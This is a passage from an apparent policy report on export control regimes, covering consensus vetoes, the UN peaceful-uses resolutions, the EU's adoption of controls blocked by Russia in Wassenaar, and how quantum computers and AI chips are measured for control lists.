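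The Australia Group has seldom taken part in inter-regime talks because of an objection from a state that belongs to the other three regimes but not to the Group. More than one state fits that description, and Brockmann, whose interviewees spoke anonymously, does not name it. The state cannot stop the Group's participants from agreeing to talks, but it can stop each of the other three regimes from agreeing. This gives it as firm a veto over the Group's formal contacts as any participant has. Experts from the MTCR and the Australia Group could usefully discuss drones that can spray, for example, because the MTCR lists the aircraft and the Australia Group lists the spraying equipment.

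A member can also use its veto to gain leverage in a dispute unrelated to the regime. After an incident at sea in 2012, Indian courts charged two Italian marines with murder. When India sought to join the MTCR in 2015, Italy withheld its consent in order to press the Indian government for an amicable settlement. India joined the following year. Although this case concerned membership, a mandate for a meeting between regimes also requires unanimity, so a member could use it as leverage in the same way.

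Russia and Ukraine both belong to Wassenaar, and after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, their opposing interests held up work on many subjects there, including contested proposals for talks with other regimes. Russia has since blocked new entries on Wassenaar's control lists.

There is a serious case for requiring consensus, because the regimes have no court or inspectors and each government applies the lists through its own law. An outvoted supplier country could leave the item off its national list, and buyers would order from that country instead. Under consensus, every member has at least accepted the rule it is supposed to enforce.

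This defence is more convincing for changes to a list than for mandates to hold talks. A meeting of experts binds nobody, so a government that opposes a list change could allow the meeting and still refuse the change later. It may prefer to refuse at the start because an agreed technical finding would be harder to reject than a proposal nobody has examined.

### Mandates, chairs and too few experts

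Even when both regimes agree to talk, their delegations may expect different discussions. One may arrive ready to discuss a new threshold, while the other may only describe its existing entry. The delegations then lose the time and political effort that went into arranging the meeting, and it becomes harder to win support for another. Brockmann's evidence that this happens comes from five current and former delegates, but no public account identifies the meetings involved.

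Brockmann recommends comparing mandates beforehand, which works if they differ only by accident because they were negotiated separately. But a member that dislikes the talks and does not want to be seen vetoing them could deliberately insist on a narrow mandate that leaves its delegates with little to say.

The chair of every regime except the Australia Group changes each year, but a list change often takes two to four years. A chair who persuades colleagues to open talks with another regime will probably have left office before the experts report. The other regime's chair will probably have changed too, and a successor may have different priorities.

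The member that chairs the MTCR customarily hosts its annual plenary. In 2018 no government volunteered to chair, and the members held no plenary. A regime without a chair has nobody of that rank to propose a joint meeting with another regime or to answer such a proposal.

Rotating the chair spreads the cost of hosting. It also brings the subject more attention in the chair's own government, because the chair usually comes from a higher political level than ordinary delegates. The officials who run the technical groups often serve for several years, and most delegations change slowly, so both can keep a joint project going if members let them. The Australia Group's permanent Australian chair gives it continuity that the other regimes lack but can do little against a veto, and the group has taken part in the fewest talks.

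The shortage of technical staff affects every other part of the work. In June 2019 Wassenaar's members had 102 national proposals and discussion papers before them, and the arrangement claimed to settle 80 percent of such proposals each year. If members set up a separate inter-regime process for each new technology, licensing offices with only one or two people to cover all the regimes would have to miss some meetings or send officials who had not read the papers. Many states, large exporters as well as small ones, also resist broadly worded controls because their licensing offices could not handle the extra applications.

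Joint meetings could save some of this time, since delegates now give the same national presentation in one regime after another. But arranging the first meetings would mean extra work before any time was saved, which makes it hard for an overstretched office to volunteer.

Governments can also limit their existing staff's participation. Bromley and Maletta, writing for SIPRI in June 2026, cite reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its officials' contact with foreign governments. The United States helped to found all four regimes and has more specialists than most members. Training programmes and better timetables would not make up for such a decision.

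### Different reasons for listing the same machine

Each regime has its own criteria for listing items. If Chinese firms sell a lathe widely, that counts against listing it in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which China has not joined, but is no formal obstacle in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Experts from the two groups could therefore agree on every measurement of the lathe and still recommend opposite decisions. Some governments have concluded from this that coordinating individual entries is of little use.

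Regimes give up on coordination too soon. Two regimes can measure an item in the same way and still set different thresholds, as they do for carbon fibre. Most governments have to reconcile the differences anyway when they merge the regimes' lists into a national one. Dozens of them do this separately after the wording has been fixed, although experts could have compared drafts beforehand.

Regimes have a stronger case for keeping separate criteria when a common measure would change what one of them controls. Some nuclear suppliers resisted using repeatability as a measure for machine tools because they doubted how well it would work for nuclear purposes, and no meeting format could resolve those doubts.

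### The case against supplier groups

Many governments outside the regimes have a more basic complaint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological and chemical weapons conventions, states give up certain weapons in return for a promise of access to the same science for peaceful purposes. The promise is in Article IV of the nuclear treaty, Article X of the biological convention and Article XI of the chemical one. Yet a country that has renounced chemical weapons and opened its factories to inspectors may still find that a group of other parties to the convention has agreed in private to restrict the chemical reactor it wants to buy.

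Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, have repeatedly complained that trade restrictions hinder this access, as Maletta and Su describe in an April 2026 analysis for SIPRI. Since 2021 China has taken the complaint to the United Nations. That year the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted further resolutions under the same title in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

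The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution sets out the objections to export control regimes most fully. Its sponsors affirm an "inalienable right" of all states to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. They express concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and object to attempts to impose unilateral measures through "non-proliferation control arrangements", a phrase that plainly includes the four regimes. They argue that such arrangements should be transparent and inclusive, and that universal, non-discriminatory agreements are the best way to deal with proliferation.

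The resolution also supports proposals for a mechanism to carry out Article X of the biological convention in full and without discrimination, and for a plan of action on Article XI of the chemical convention. Both would move the debate about access into bodies where every party to the treaty is represented.

The First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, approved the draft in November 2024 by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. It voted separately on whether to keep the paragraph about undue restrictions.

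| State | Paragraph on "undue" restrictions | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, South Africa, Kazakhstan | For | For |
| Brazil, Singapore | Abstained | For |
| Mexico | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Abstained |
| United States, Britain, Japan, all EU members | Against | Against |

Membership of the regimes does not fully explain how states voted. Russia, Brazil and South Africa each belong to at least two regimes and supported a resolution critical of them. India and Mexico were once sceptical of the regimes but have each since joined at least one, and neither supported the resolution. India also voted to remove the paragraph on undue restrictions. Membership seems to have changed India's view of the restrictions, although it is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

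States can also support both the resolution and export controls. Kazakhstan formally adheres to the Australia Group's guidelines, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) lists it among the 27 co-sponsors of the first resolution. The 2024 text describes proliferation as a threat to peace and includes a warning to states not to abuse the right to peaceful uses. Governments can accept checks on where centrifuge parts are going and still object to a small group of states writing the control list.

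The latest resolution passed on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the result and said that abusing export controls to build a "technology iron curtain" had no popular support (Wan and Cao, *Promoting the peaceful use of technology and international cooperation is the will of the people*, Xinhua, 2026). He linked the resolution to the rapid development of AI and other new technologies, and to a widening technological gap between rich and poor countries. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had stressed a larger role for the UN when the First Committee approved the draft five weeks earlier (*China's resolution on peaceful uses of technology wins broad international support*, Yicai, 2026).

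### What the suppliers answer

Suppliers reply that export controls are how they comply with the treaties. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must not help anyone make chemical weapons, and it can hardly meet that duty without checking what its companies sell. Resolution 1540 requires every state, including those that voted for the peaceful-uses resolutions, to control such exports. Since 2004, the regimes' members have presented their lists partly as a public service to governments that must meet this obligation but lack the experts to write their own.

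They also argue that licensing makes trade possible. A government has less reason to forbid the sale of a fermenter if it can use a licence to learn about the buyer, attach conditions and obtain assurances. Brockmann likewise describes export controls as a system for ensuring that sensitive transfers serve peaceful uses, and notes that officials learn more about the trade even when they refuse no sales. Bromley and Maletta add that the controls agreed in the regimes apply to all destinations, unlike sanctions, which target a particular state or buyer.

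Both sides can accept much of the same text. The 2024 resolution urges states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", which is close to the wording of Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They disagree over who decides what is incompatible. At present the supplier's government does, and the buyer cannot appeal to the regime and usually cannot see the evidence.

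Secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to defend their export controls, as well as to coordinate them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group maintains that refusals are rare, and if that is true, the restrictions are much lighter than critics suppose. But the denial notices that could prove it are confidential, and a government that has never seen them has no strong reason to believe the claim.

The answer also fits some regimes better than others. Nuclear, chemical and biological suppliers can point to a treaty that forbids them to assist a weapons programme. Wassenaar's members mostly cannot, because states may lawfully own tanks and fighter aircraft, and Resolution 1540 does not cover conventional arms. The answer fits least well when a member uses controls for its own advantage. The United States openly includes "strategic technology leadership" among the aims of its export controls, and the Trump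 administration has used them to bargain in trade talks with China. The United States imposed those measures on its own authority, but a targeted government may not distinguish carefully between a national list and a regime's.

Distrust of this kind makes it harder for the regimes to work with treaty bodies. Formal contact between the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA has been difficult partly because IAEA members outside the group have reservations about it. The agency's Board showed the same reluctance in 1993, when it declined to add suppliers' changes to its reporting list automatically. To help ease this distrust, the Australia Group held regional meetings for Latin American states in 2017 and African states in 2018. Such meetings can explain the group's lists but don't give participants a vote on them.

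### China as critic, member and possible applicant

China argues on behalf of states outside the regimes, although it has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004. It applied to join the MTCR that same year but was not admitted. In a 2022 statement, its foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing regimes into a new COCOM, the Cold War embargo group. In its diplomacy around that year's resolution, China left open alternative arrangements. The 2024 text is milder, suggesting only that states might formulate "guiding principles as appropriate".

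Over the same period China built one of the world's broadest systems of national export controls. Maletta and Su describe how China has claimed authority over Chinese-origin goods that foreign companies re-export, a practice it had criticised when only the United States did it. Since 2023 the country has restricted a growing range of critical minerals, including some that governments do not generally regard as dual-use items. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, and in January 2026 it banned all exports of dual-use items to military users in Japan.

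Chinese officials see no contradiction. They present the measures as a defence of national security, and the commerce ministry said those against Japan were meant to curb "remilitarization". That position is hard to reconcile with China's own resolutions, because its licensing of minerals has imposed costs and delays on buyers everywhere, not only on those it meant to punish. But the complaint of a country that has no such controls and simply wants to buy a machine still stands.

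Accounts differ on whether China ever applied to join Wassenaar. According to Bromley and Maletta, it applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members were concerned about its proliferation record. In *Will China join or kill this 30-year-old weapon control club?* (South China Morning Post, 2026), a diplomatic source in Vienna, where Wassenaar is based, says China had "never actually applied". An anonymous source is weak evidence, but the Chinese ministry's own history mentions five rounds of dialogue with Wassenaar, the last in 2008, and the newspaper found a formal application only to the missile regime. Some accounts may treat the dialogue as an application.

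An applicant to Wassenaar has to produce and export relevant goods, maintain effective controls and win the consent of all 42 members. China meets the first condition, and some of its control lists, including the one for drones, already borrow from Wassenaar's. The main barrier is consent. As early as 2000, the US official William Reinsch told a Senate hearing that other members saw China as a market rather than a threat. The Vienna source expected members to disagree over an application today, and named Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan among those that might differ.

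Chinese membership of Wassenaar would help with the refused lathe in the earlier example, because Chinese officials would receive Germany's notice. Widespread Chinese production would also no longer count as foreign availability, which now weakens the case for keeping some items on the lists. But China would gain a veto over the lists and over every mandate for talks with another regime. It would also see information that some members now share partly because China cannot see it. Governments that want Wassenaar to restrain China's military industry would lose more than they gained. Those that mainly want the same rules to apply to every large exporter might take the opposite view. Wassenaar has no procedure for deciding which purpose should come first.

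### What better procedure could change

These obstacles can be sorted by whether they would remain if every delegation had enough experts, a matching mandate and a chair with time to finish the work. A year without a plenary, like 2018, would probably not recur if members had a standing arrangement for hosting it. Shared briefings would spare small delegations some of the repetition. Comparing mandates in advance would prevent meetings from failing through carelessness.

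Better preparation is less likely to have helped in the dispute over machine tools, since it might only have brought the experts to their disagreement sooner. Italy's quarrel with India was between the two governments, and no rule about technical talks would have affected it. Such a rule also would not sway a government that wants to limit what its rivals learn, or to sell what they refuse to sell.

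The objection that kept the Australia Group out of talks lies somewhere between the two. Members could agree once, in general terms, that experts may compare published list entries without seeking a new mandate each time. A single state could then no longer block individual meetings. But each regime would have to adopt that rule by consensus, so a state that objects to the meetings could block the rule as well.

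## Controls adopted when consensus fails

When a veto blocks a new control in a regime, governments can still adopt it in national law. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. Other members have responded with like-minded controls, which are matching controls that a group of states adopts outside a regime whose consensus is blocked. They have added similar entries for quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printers to their national lists. According to SIPRI, these items had already been proposed and discussed within Wassenaar, so governments had a common text to work from.

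### What Russia blocked and what it let through

Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, and Russia's reasons for refusing any particular entry are not public. The best available account of its general position is WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), which summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to this summary, Russia values its seat for the international status it brings. It also wants to ensure that the Arrangement is not directed against it, and to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

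Russia has some grounds for the second concern. Wassenaar's members agreed not to designate any adversary, yet most of the governments that want the new entries now embargo Russia. Still, a new entry would hardly change what Russia can buy, because those governments already refuse such sales under their sanctions. Russia's veto has more effect on sales to other countries, because it leaves suppliers with no shared duty to require licenses for them.

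Wassenaar has continued to update its lists. After the pandemic, members held their first plenary since 2019 in late 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". The statements for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all report updates, which in 2025 included changes to the entries for seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders. The European Commission described the 2024 changes as few and blamed Russia's behaviour.

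Some of the agreed changes cover technologies similar to those in the blocked ones. For example, Wassenaar members agreed to the 2024 control on know-how for making 3D-printing powders while the United States and others were controlling metal printers without Wassenaar's agreement. Russia is evidently not refusing all work on emerging technologies, but the public record does not show why one entry passed and another failed.

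The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, at the end of South Korea's year in the chair. No statement of its results had appeared by 5 December.

### Different lists in a single market

European governments first acted separately. Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, require a licence for items not on the common list. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the states that used national lists to control emerging technologies. These lists differed in wording, legal form and coverage.

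These differences matter more in the EU than elsewhere because most dual-use items can move between member states without a licence. If France lists a refrigerator for quantum computers and a neighbouring state does not, a French company needs a licence to sell it to Malaysia, but a trader in the neighbouring state could buy it from France and export it without one. The Commission calls this "forum shopping". The concern was realistic because more than half of the member states had controls beyond the common list, according to a European Parliament briefing reported in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

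Article 10 offers a partial remedy. It allows, but does not oblige, a member state to require a licence for an item on another's national list. The Commission publishes a compilation of those lists so that governments and exporters can find the entries, most recently in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). In January 2025 the Commission described one member state's use of Article 10 during the previous year as a success, according to minutes published by the Council of the European Union.

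In April 2025 the Commission also issued a non-binding recommendation on coordinating national control lists before governments adopt them. Even perfect coordination would have left each of the 27 governments to pass its own rules.

### The American exception for matching controls

No regime committed countries to adopting the same controls, so the United States had to encourage others to adopt them. It used a licence exception, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced on 6 September 2024.

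The rule created 18 new list entries and revised nine others. It requires a licence to export the items to any country, but License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls") exempts countries that have adopted equivalent controls. A table on the Bureau's website shows which countries qualify for which items. A country that controls quantum computers but not metal printers can therefore receive only the quantum computers without a licence.

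For a country that does not qualify, the treatment depends on where it stands in American regulations:

- Applications to export to most Wassenaar members have a presumption of approval. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* notes that Russia and Malta are among the exceptions.
- Applications for countries of national security concern or under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, have a presumption of denial.
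- Officials consider applications for other countries, such as Brazil, case by case.

An ally that delays adopting the controls would probably still get the goods, but its companies would have to wait for a licence. This gives the ally a commercial reason to adopt the controls and American exporters a reason to lobby for it to do so. Wassenaar offers no comparable incentive, because members that apply an agreed control get no easier access to one another's exports.

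The item-by-item table was awkward for the EU. At a meeting in December 2024, one member state said it had discussed eligibility with American officials during the Wassenaar plenary. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025) records that several delegations wanted to explain to Washington that one EU country's list could apply in another. Their argument was legally correct, but an American official could reasonably reply that Article 10 permits, but does not require, a second country to apply the list.

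The United States normally controls conventional weapons technology on national security grounds, following a unanimous regime decision. Because there was no such decision this time, the Bureau added regional stability as a second ground and openly described that part of the control as unilateral. American law also requires the government to seek to add these items to the relevant regime's list, so officials must keep pursuing their listing in Vienna even though Russia has blocked it.

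### One quantum computer entry in several laws

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states, and a sufficiently large and reliable machine could break some widely used encryption. Today's qubits are error-prone, so their number alone is a poor guide to what a machine can do. The list entry therefore combines two control parameters, the number of working physical qubits and the error rate of a basic operation called a controlled-NOT (C-NOT), in which the state of one qubit determines whether another flips.

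The American entry, 4A906, sets a different error threshold for each range of qubits.

| Working physical qubits | Covered if the C-NOT error is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The entry covers a machine with 150 qubits and an error rate of 0.1 percent, but not one with 72 qubits and the same error rate. The error-rate threshold rises with the number of qubits because designers can use extra qubits to detect and correct errors.

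France adopted these eight ranges in March 2024, Britain in April and Canada in July. The American rule followed in September 2024 and the EU's common list in November 2025. The texts also use the same unusual terms, counting only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". The EU's entry for quantum computers is 4A506. Its entry for the refrigerators that cool them is 3A504, similar to the American 3A904. In both systems, the middle digit distinguishes these items from those agreed by a regime.

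A maker of quantum computers can therefore measure its machine once and know whether it is controlled in France, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, while a lathe maker has to prove both accuracy and repeatability. The quantum entries match even though the regime concerned never adopted them, whereas the machine tool conflict arose between two regimes that each had full consensus among their members. Agreement on wording seems to depend more on whether the same experts drafted the text than on whether a regime formally approved it.

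Governments with matching control list entries can still apply different licensing rules, because the entries don't include the rules on sharing technology with foreign staff. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports of quantum technology from individual licences, even for staff from countries such as China, provided employers file annual reports. More than half of American degrees in quantum-related fields go to temporary residents, and the Bureau concluded that a licence requirement would be "devastating" to progress. It kept the licence requirement for know-how about metal printers.

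### Chipmaking equipment and Britain's parallel list

The like-minded states have had most difficulty acting together on chipmaking. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. The EU's new control list entry, quoted in the slide presentation *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, covers any lithography machine whose light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes the most advanced type. A machine with a longer wavelength is covered only if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align a new layer with the previous one to within 1.5 nanometres.

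The alignment figure determines how many older machines a government controls. The Netherlands cooperated with the United States on restricting sales to China in 2019 and January 2023. In October 2023, however, the United States unilaterally extended its controls to two older generations of lithography machine made only by the Dutch company ASML, according to WorldECR's 2025 account of the Parliament's briefing. Under Wassenaar's procedure, the Dutch government could have vetoed such a change to the common text. Like-minded controls give a smaller partner no veto, and the Commission argued that the lack of a common European position left individual member states exposed to this kind of pressure.

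Britain's legal task is simpler, because ministers can amend its control lists without showing that any regime has agreed. It put its 2024 entries in a national schedule, separate from the list it inherited from the EU. In October 2026 the government announced further changes to both lists. In its notice, the Export Control Joint Unit distinguished changes agreed in the regimes' 2025 reviews from others made under Britain's "wider international commitments". The second group includes chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials.

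The government expected those changes to come into force in early December 2026, about two weeks after the EU's update took effect on 20 November. Exports of dual-use items from Northern Ireland remain under EU rules, so companies there had to apply the new EU entries before companies in Great Britain expected to apply the British ones.

### How the EU put blocked items on its common list

The Commission can't freely add items to the EU's common list. It acknowledges that the EU has no authority to adopt uniform export controls independently of the regimes, except on cyber-surveillance items. It says this is because individual states hold the membership of regimes such as Wassenaar.

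Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the European Commission amend the list by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given to it by the Council and the European Parliament. The rule takes effect unless one of them objects. Amendments must conform to commitments that member states have accepted "as members" of the export control regimes, or to treaties they have ratified. Until 2025, this meant copying what the regimes had decided.

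In January 2024 the Commission published a White Paper that called the multilateral approach "the first best way" to develop controls but sought an alternative for cases where it was blocked. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that the paper identified Article 17 as a possible way to control items when most regime members supported doing so. That May, the Council of the European Union invited the Commission to examine using Article 17 in this way for "temporarily introducing new items". Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed the idea of adding to EU law controls that Russia had blocked from formal adoption.

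The member states agreed that controls were needed but did not quickly settle on a legal route. By December 2024 they all agreed that the matter was urgent, and the Council's working party was considering two options in detail. Member states were still discussing the legal route in January 2025. Most of the discussion is redacted in the published minutes, so outsiders cannot tell which objections governments raised or how those objections were answered.

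On 23 May 2025, the member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission sent the documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts a week later and adopted the act on 8 September. The Parliament had until 8 November to object. The new list appeared on 14 November as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) and took effect the next day.

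It added quantum computers and their components, advanced computing chips, equipment for making and testing chips, metal 3D printers and high-temperature coatings. For companies, this replaced much of the patchwork of national controls with one binding text. The Netherlands then adjusted its national measures to fit the common list, according to Hogan Lovells.

In 2024 the Council spoke of introducing items temporarily, but the regulation sets no expiry date. Its two articles only replace the list and specify when the change takes effect. The entries stay on the list until someone removes them, though the Commission can renumber them as ordinary regime controls if Wassenaar adopts them.

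### Can a blocked commitment count as one made in the Arrangement?

The European Commission's legal argument depends on a distinction between a regime adopting a control and its members accepting one. The explanatory memorandum in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) says that Article 17 includes certain commitments that states made as Wassenaar members, even though the Arrangement has "not yet" added them to its list.

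The wording of Article 17 gives this some support, because it refers to commitments that states have accepted and does not say that the whole regime must have adopted them. Because Wassenaar's commitments are political, they can be seen as separate but identical national undertakings. On this reading, Russia can keep an entry off the common list, but France or Germany can still undertake to apply it. The states concerned had also discussed the items in Wassenaar, and each could already have imposed the controls alone under Article 9.

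Wassenaar decides by consensus, so when one member blocks a proposal, the Arrangement's rules do not commit the others to it. If the others then promise one another to apply the proposal anyway, they are making a new agreement, and it is not obvious that they make it "as members" just because they all belong to Wassenaar. According to the regulation's preamble, decisions about controlled items are taken "within the framework of internationally agreed dual-use controls". An entry that Russia vetoed fits this description only if agreement among some of the members is enough.

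A broad reading would also remove most of the limit that Article 17 places on the Commission. If a joint declaration by member states is enough, they could declare a commitment on any item, including one that nobody had proposed in Vienna. The Commission would then have the independent power over export controls that it says the EU lacks. Under EU law, the Parliament and the Council could create that power by amending the Dual-Use Regulation, but this would take longer, and governments that guard their control over security policy might refuse.

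The Commission's argument is therefore strongest for an entry that members proposed in Wassenaar, that its experts examined and that failed only because of a veto. Article 17 can plausibly cover such an entry because the Arrangement worked on the text and the member states' commitment grew out of that work. The argument is much weaker for an item with no such history. Because proposals are confidential, an exporter who wanted to challenge an entry could not easily find out whether it had gone through this process.

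A court might have to decide whether the entry is valid if, for example, a company that had been refused a licence for a quantum computer challenged it. Such a challenge is less likely because all 27 governments consented and neither the Parliament nor the Council objected, but this would not create a legal power that Article 17 does not contain.

Cyprus further complicates the wording because it is the one EU state outside Wassenaar and so cannot have accepted anything as a member. The notice of 23 May avoids this problem by using the word "also", meaning that all 27 states accepted the commitments and 26 of them did so as Wassenaar members too. Cyprus's position is not a serious legal obstacle, because the common list has never depended on every EU state belonging to every regime. For instance, the nine EU states outside the MTCR all apply its entries.

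But the case of Cyprus suggests that the notice is more like an agreement among EU governments than the implementation of a decision taken in Vienna. Nobody needs to ask Cyprus whether it agrees to an ordinary Wassenaar entry, because the Arrangement's decision provides the commitment and EU law extends it to all member states. In this case, the member states thought it worth recording that all of them had accepted.

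The Commission used the route again in Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which appeared on 19 November 2026 and took effect the next day, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The regulation expanded the chipmaking entry, 3B501, to cover equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, making masks for the most advanced lithography, and cleaning single wafers. It also added to the electronics entry, 3A501. Both entries belong to the series the EU uses for its like-minded controls. The Council first described the route as a temporary measure, but it has become part of the annual update.

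Controls adopted without consensus have also begun to take effect faster. Wassenaar members failed to adopt a set of proposals at their November 2023 plenary, and the first EU-wide controls on blocked items took effect almost two years later. The 2026 update brought the regimes' 2025 decisions and the additional commitments into force together, less than a year after Wassenaar's December 2025 plenary.

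### Who is bound, and who hears about a refusal

Like-minded controls have much the same effect among the states that adopt them as a Wassenaar entry would have had. Companies face the same thresholds, and a buyer cannot avoid the licence requirement for a quantum computer by ordering from Canada instead of France. When only a few countries can make a technology, these controls may be nearly as effective as a regime decision. Whether the Netherlands grants ASML an export licence affects a chip factory in China far more than whether Argentina controls lithography machines.

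The advantage shrinks as more countries learn to make the product. Wassenaar members that have not adopted the quantum entry, including Russia, have not committed to licensing exports of the computers it covers, so they would break no commitment by selling one to a buyer that France has refused.

When countries adopt the same control outside Wassenaar, one may not know that another has refused an export. If Germany refuses to export a quantum computer, the other EU authorities can learn of this through the EU's own system, as with any refusal. Germany has no duty to tell the United States, Japan or Britain, although all three control the same machine, because Wassenaar's rules on reporting refusals apply to items on its lists and this machine is not on them. If one of those three then approved the sale, it would not have to tell Germany.

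Germany could raise the case voluntarily in Wassenaar's general exchange of information, but Russia would then receive the warning too. Germany is more likely to tell its closest partners privately, which leaves out the members that most need the information. Some exchanges are wider. In January 2025, during a discussion of sanctions on Russia, the Commission told member states that it had invited them to share their 2024 licensing data with the United States. Such data can reveal past sales to sensitive countries, but it does not give licensing officers warning of pending applications.

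Cooperation among the adopters also depends on continued trust. In the same month, the United States announced an export rule for AI chips that put 10 EU member states in its most favoured group and the other 17 in a less favoured one, although they applied a common list of controlled items. Many member states objected to being divided, and the Commission partly linked the decision to the EU's fragmented controls. The United States later withdrew the rule.

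Russia's veto has so far delayed these controls more than prevented them, largely because Wassenaar's experts had written the entries before Russia blocked them. Some governments have discussed continuing without Russia, which cannot be expelled without its consent. If they also draft entries elsewhere, members such as India and South Africa could lose their chance to comment before the main suppliers adopt them, and would have less reason to copy them afterwards.

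## What an export control can name in an AI system

The chips and quantum computers that like-minded governments have added to their lists are objects with measurable properties. Most of an AI system is harder to inspect. A government could try to control the chips a developer buys, the computing power it rents, the file of model weights (the numbers learned in training), the engineers' knowledge of how to train the model, or the finished model's capabilities, such as finding flaws in software.

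| Possible object of control | Who lists it in December 2026 | What a licensing officer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The EU and the US list advanced chips; Wassenaar and China list fast computers | Data sheets, quantities, the buyer and its owners |
| Remote access to computing power | Nobody lists it as an item; the US licenses chips for data centres that sell it to Chinese companies | Who owns the customer and how much capacity it rents |
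| Model weights | No known entry; the US removed its own in November 2026 | The developer's training records, and whether the weights are public |
| Technical knowledge | Wassenaar, the EU and the US list know-how for making some computers and hacking tools; China lists some AI techniques | Contracts, correspondence and staff |
| A capability | Nobody | Test results, if someone has run the tests |

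### Two ways to measure one chip

Wassenaar's entry for computers, 4A003, uses a control parameter called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which adds up the speed of all the processors in a machine:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

*R* is a processor's peak speed in 64-bit calculations, in trillions of operations per second (teraFLOPS). *W* is a weight of 0.9 for a "vector processor", which has special hardware for handling long rows of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. In the 2023 edition of the list, the entry covered computers above 70 weighted teraFLOPS.

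Scientists who simulate airflow or a nuclear explosion need 64-bit precision, because small rounding errors add up. AI models tolerate rounding well, so their developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The US chip entry, 3A090, therefore counts operations at any precision:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × the bit length of the numbers.
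- Performance density = TPP ÷ the area of the chip in square millimetres.

Engineers count a multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its total processing performance (TPP) is the highest value it achieves at any of them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if the performance density is 5.92 or more.

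The two measures are far apart for Nvidia's H100, one of the chips most widely used to train AI models. The figures are Nvidia's own, for the fastest version of the chip.

| | Wassenaar's computer entry | US chip entry |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed that counts | 67 teraFLOPS at 64 bits | 989 teraFLOPS at 16 bits |
| Calculation | 0.3 × 67 | 989 × 16 |
| Result | 20 | 15,824 |
| Threshold | 70 | 4,800 |

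One H100 has more than three times the TPP that the US entry requires. Its density, 15,824 divided by 814 square millimetres, is about 19. Under Wassenaar's measure, the chip stays below the threshold even at the higher weight of 0.9, which gives 60. A server with eight H100s reaches about 161 at the lower weight and is covered. But 64-bit performance is a poor guide to a chip's value for AI. Nvidia's newer B300 is much faster than the H100 at AI work, but eight of them reach only about 10 teraFLOPS at 64 bits. They would add 3 to a server's APP, or 9 at the higher weight.

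The American measure suits AI better, but a company can still design a chip to fall just below its thresholds. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The looser part of the entry, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2, so neither part covered the H20. The chip also had faster memory than the H100, which helps in running a trained model, but neither formula measures memory speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia individually that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

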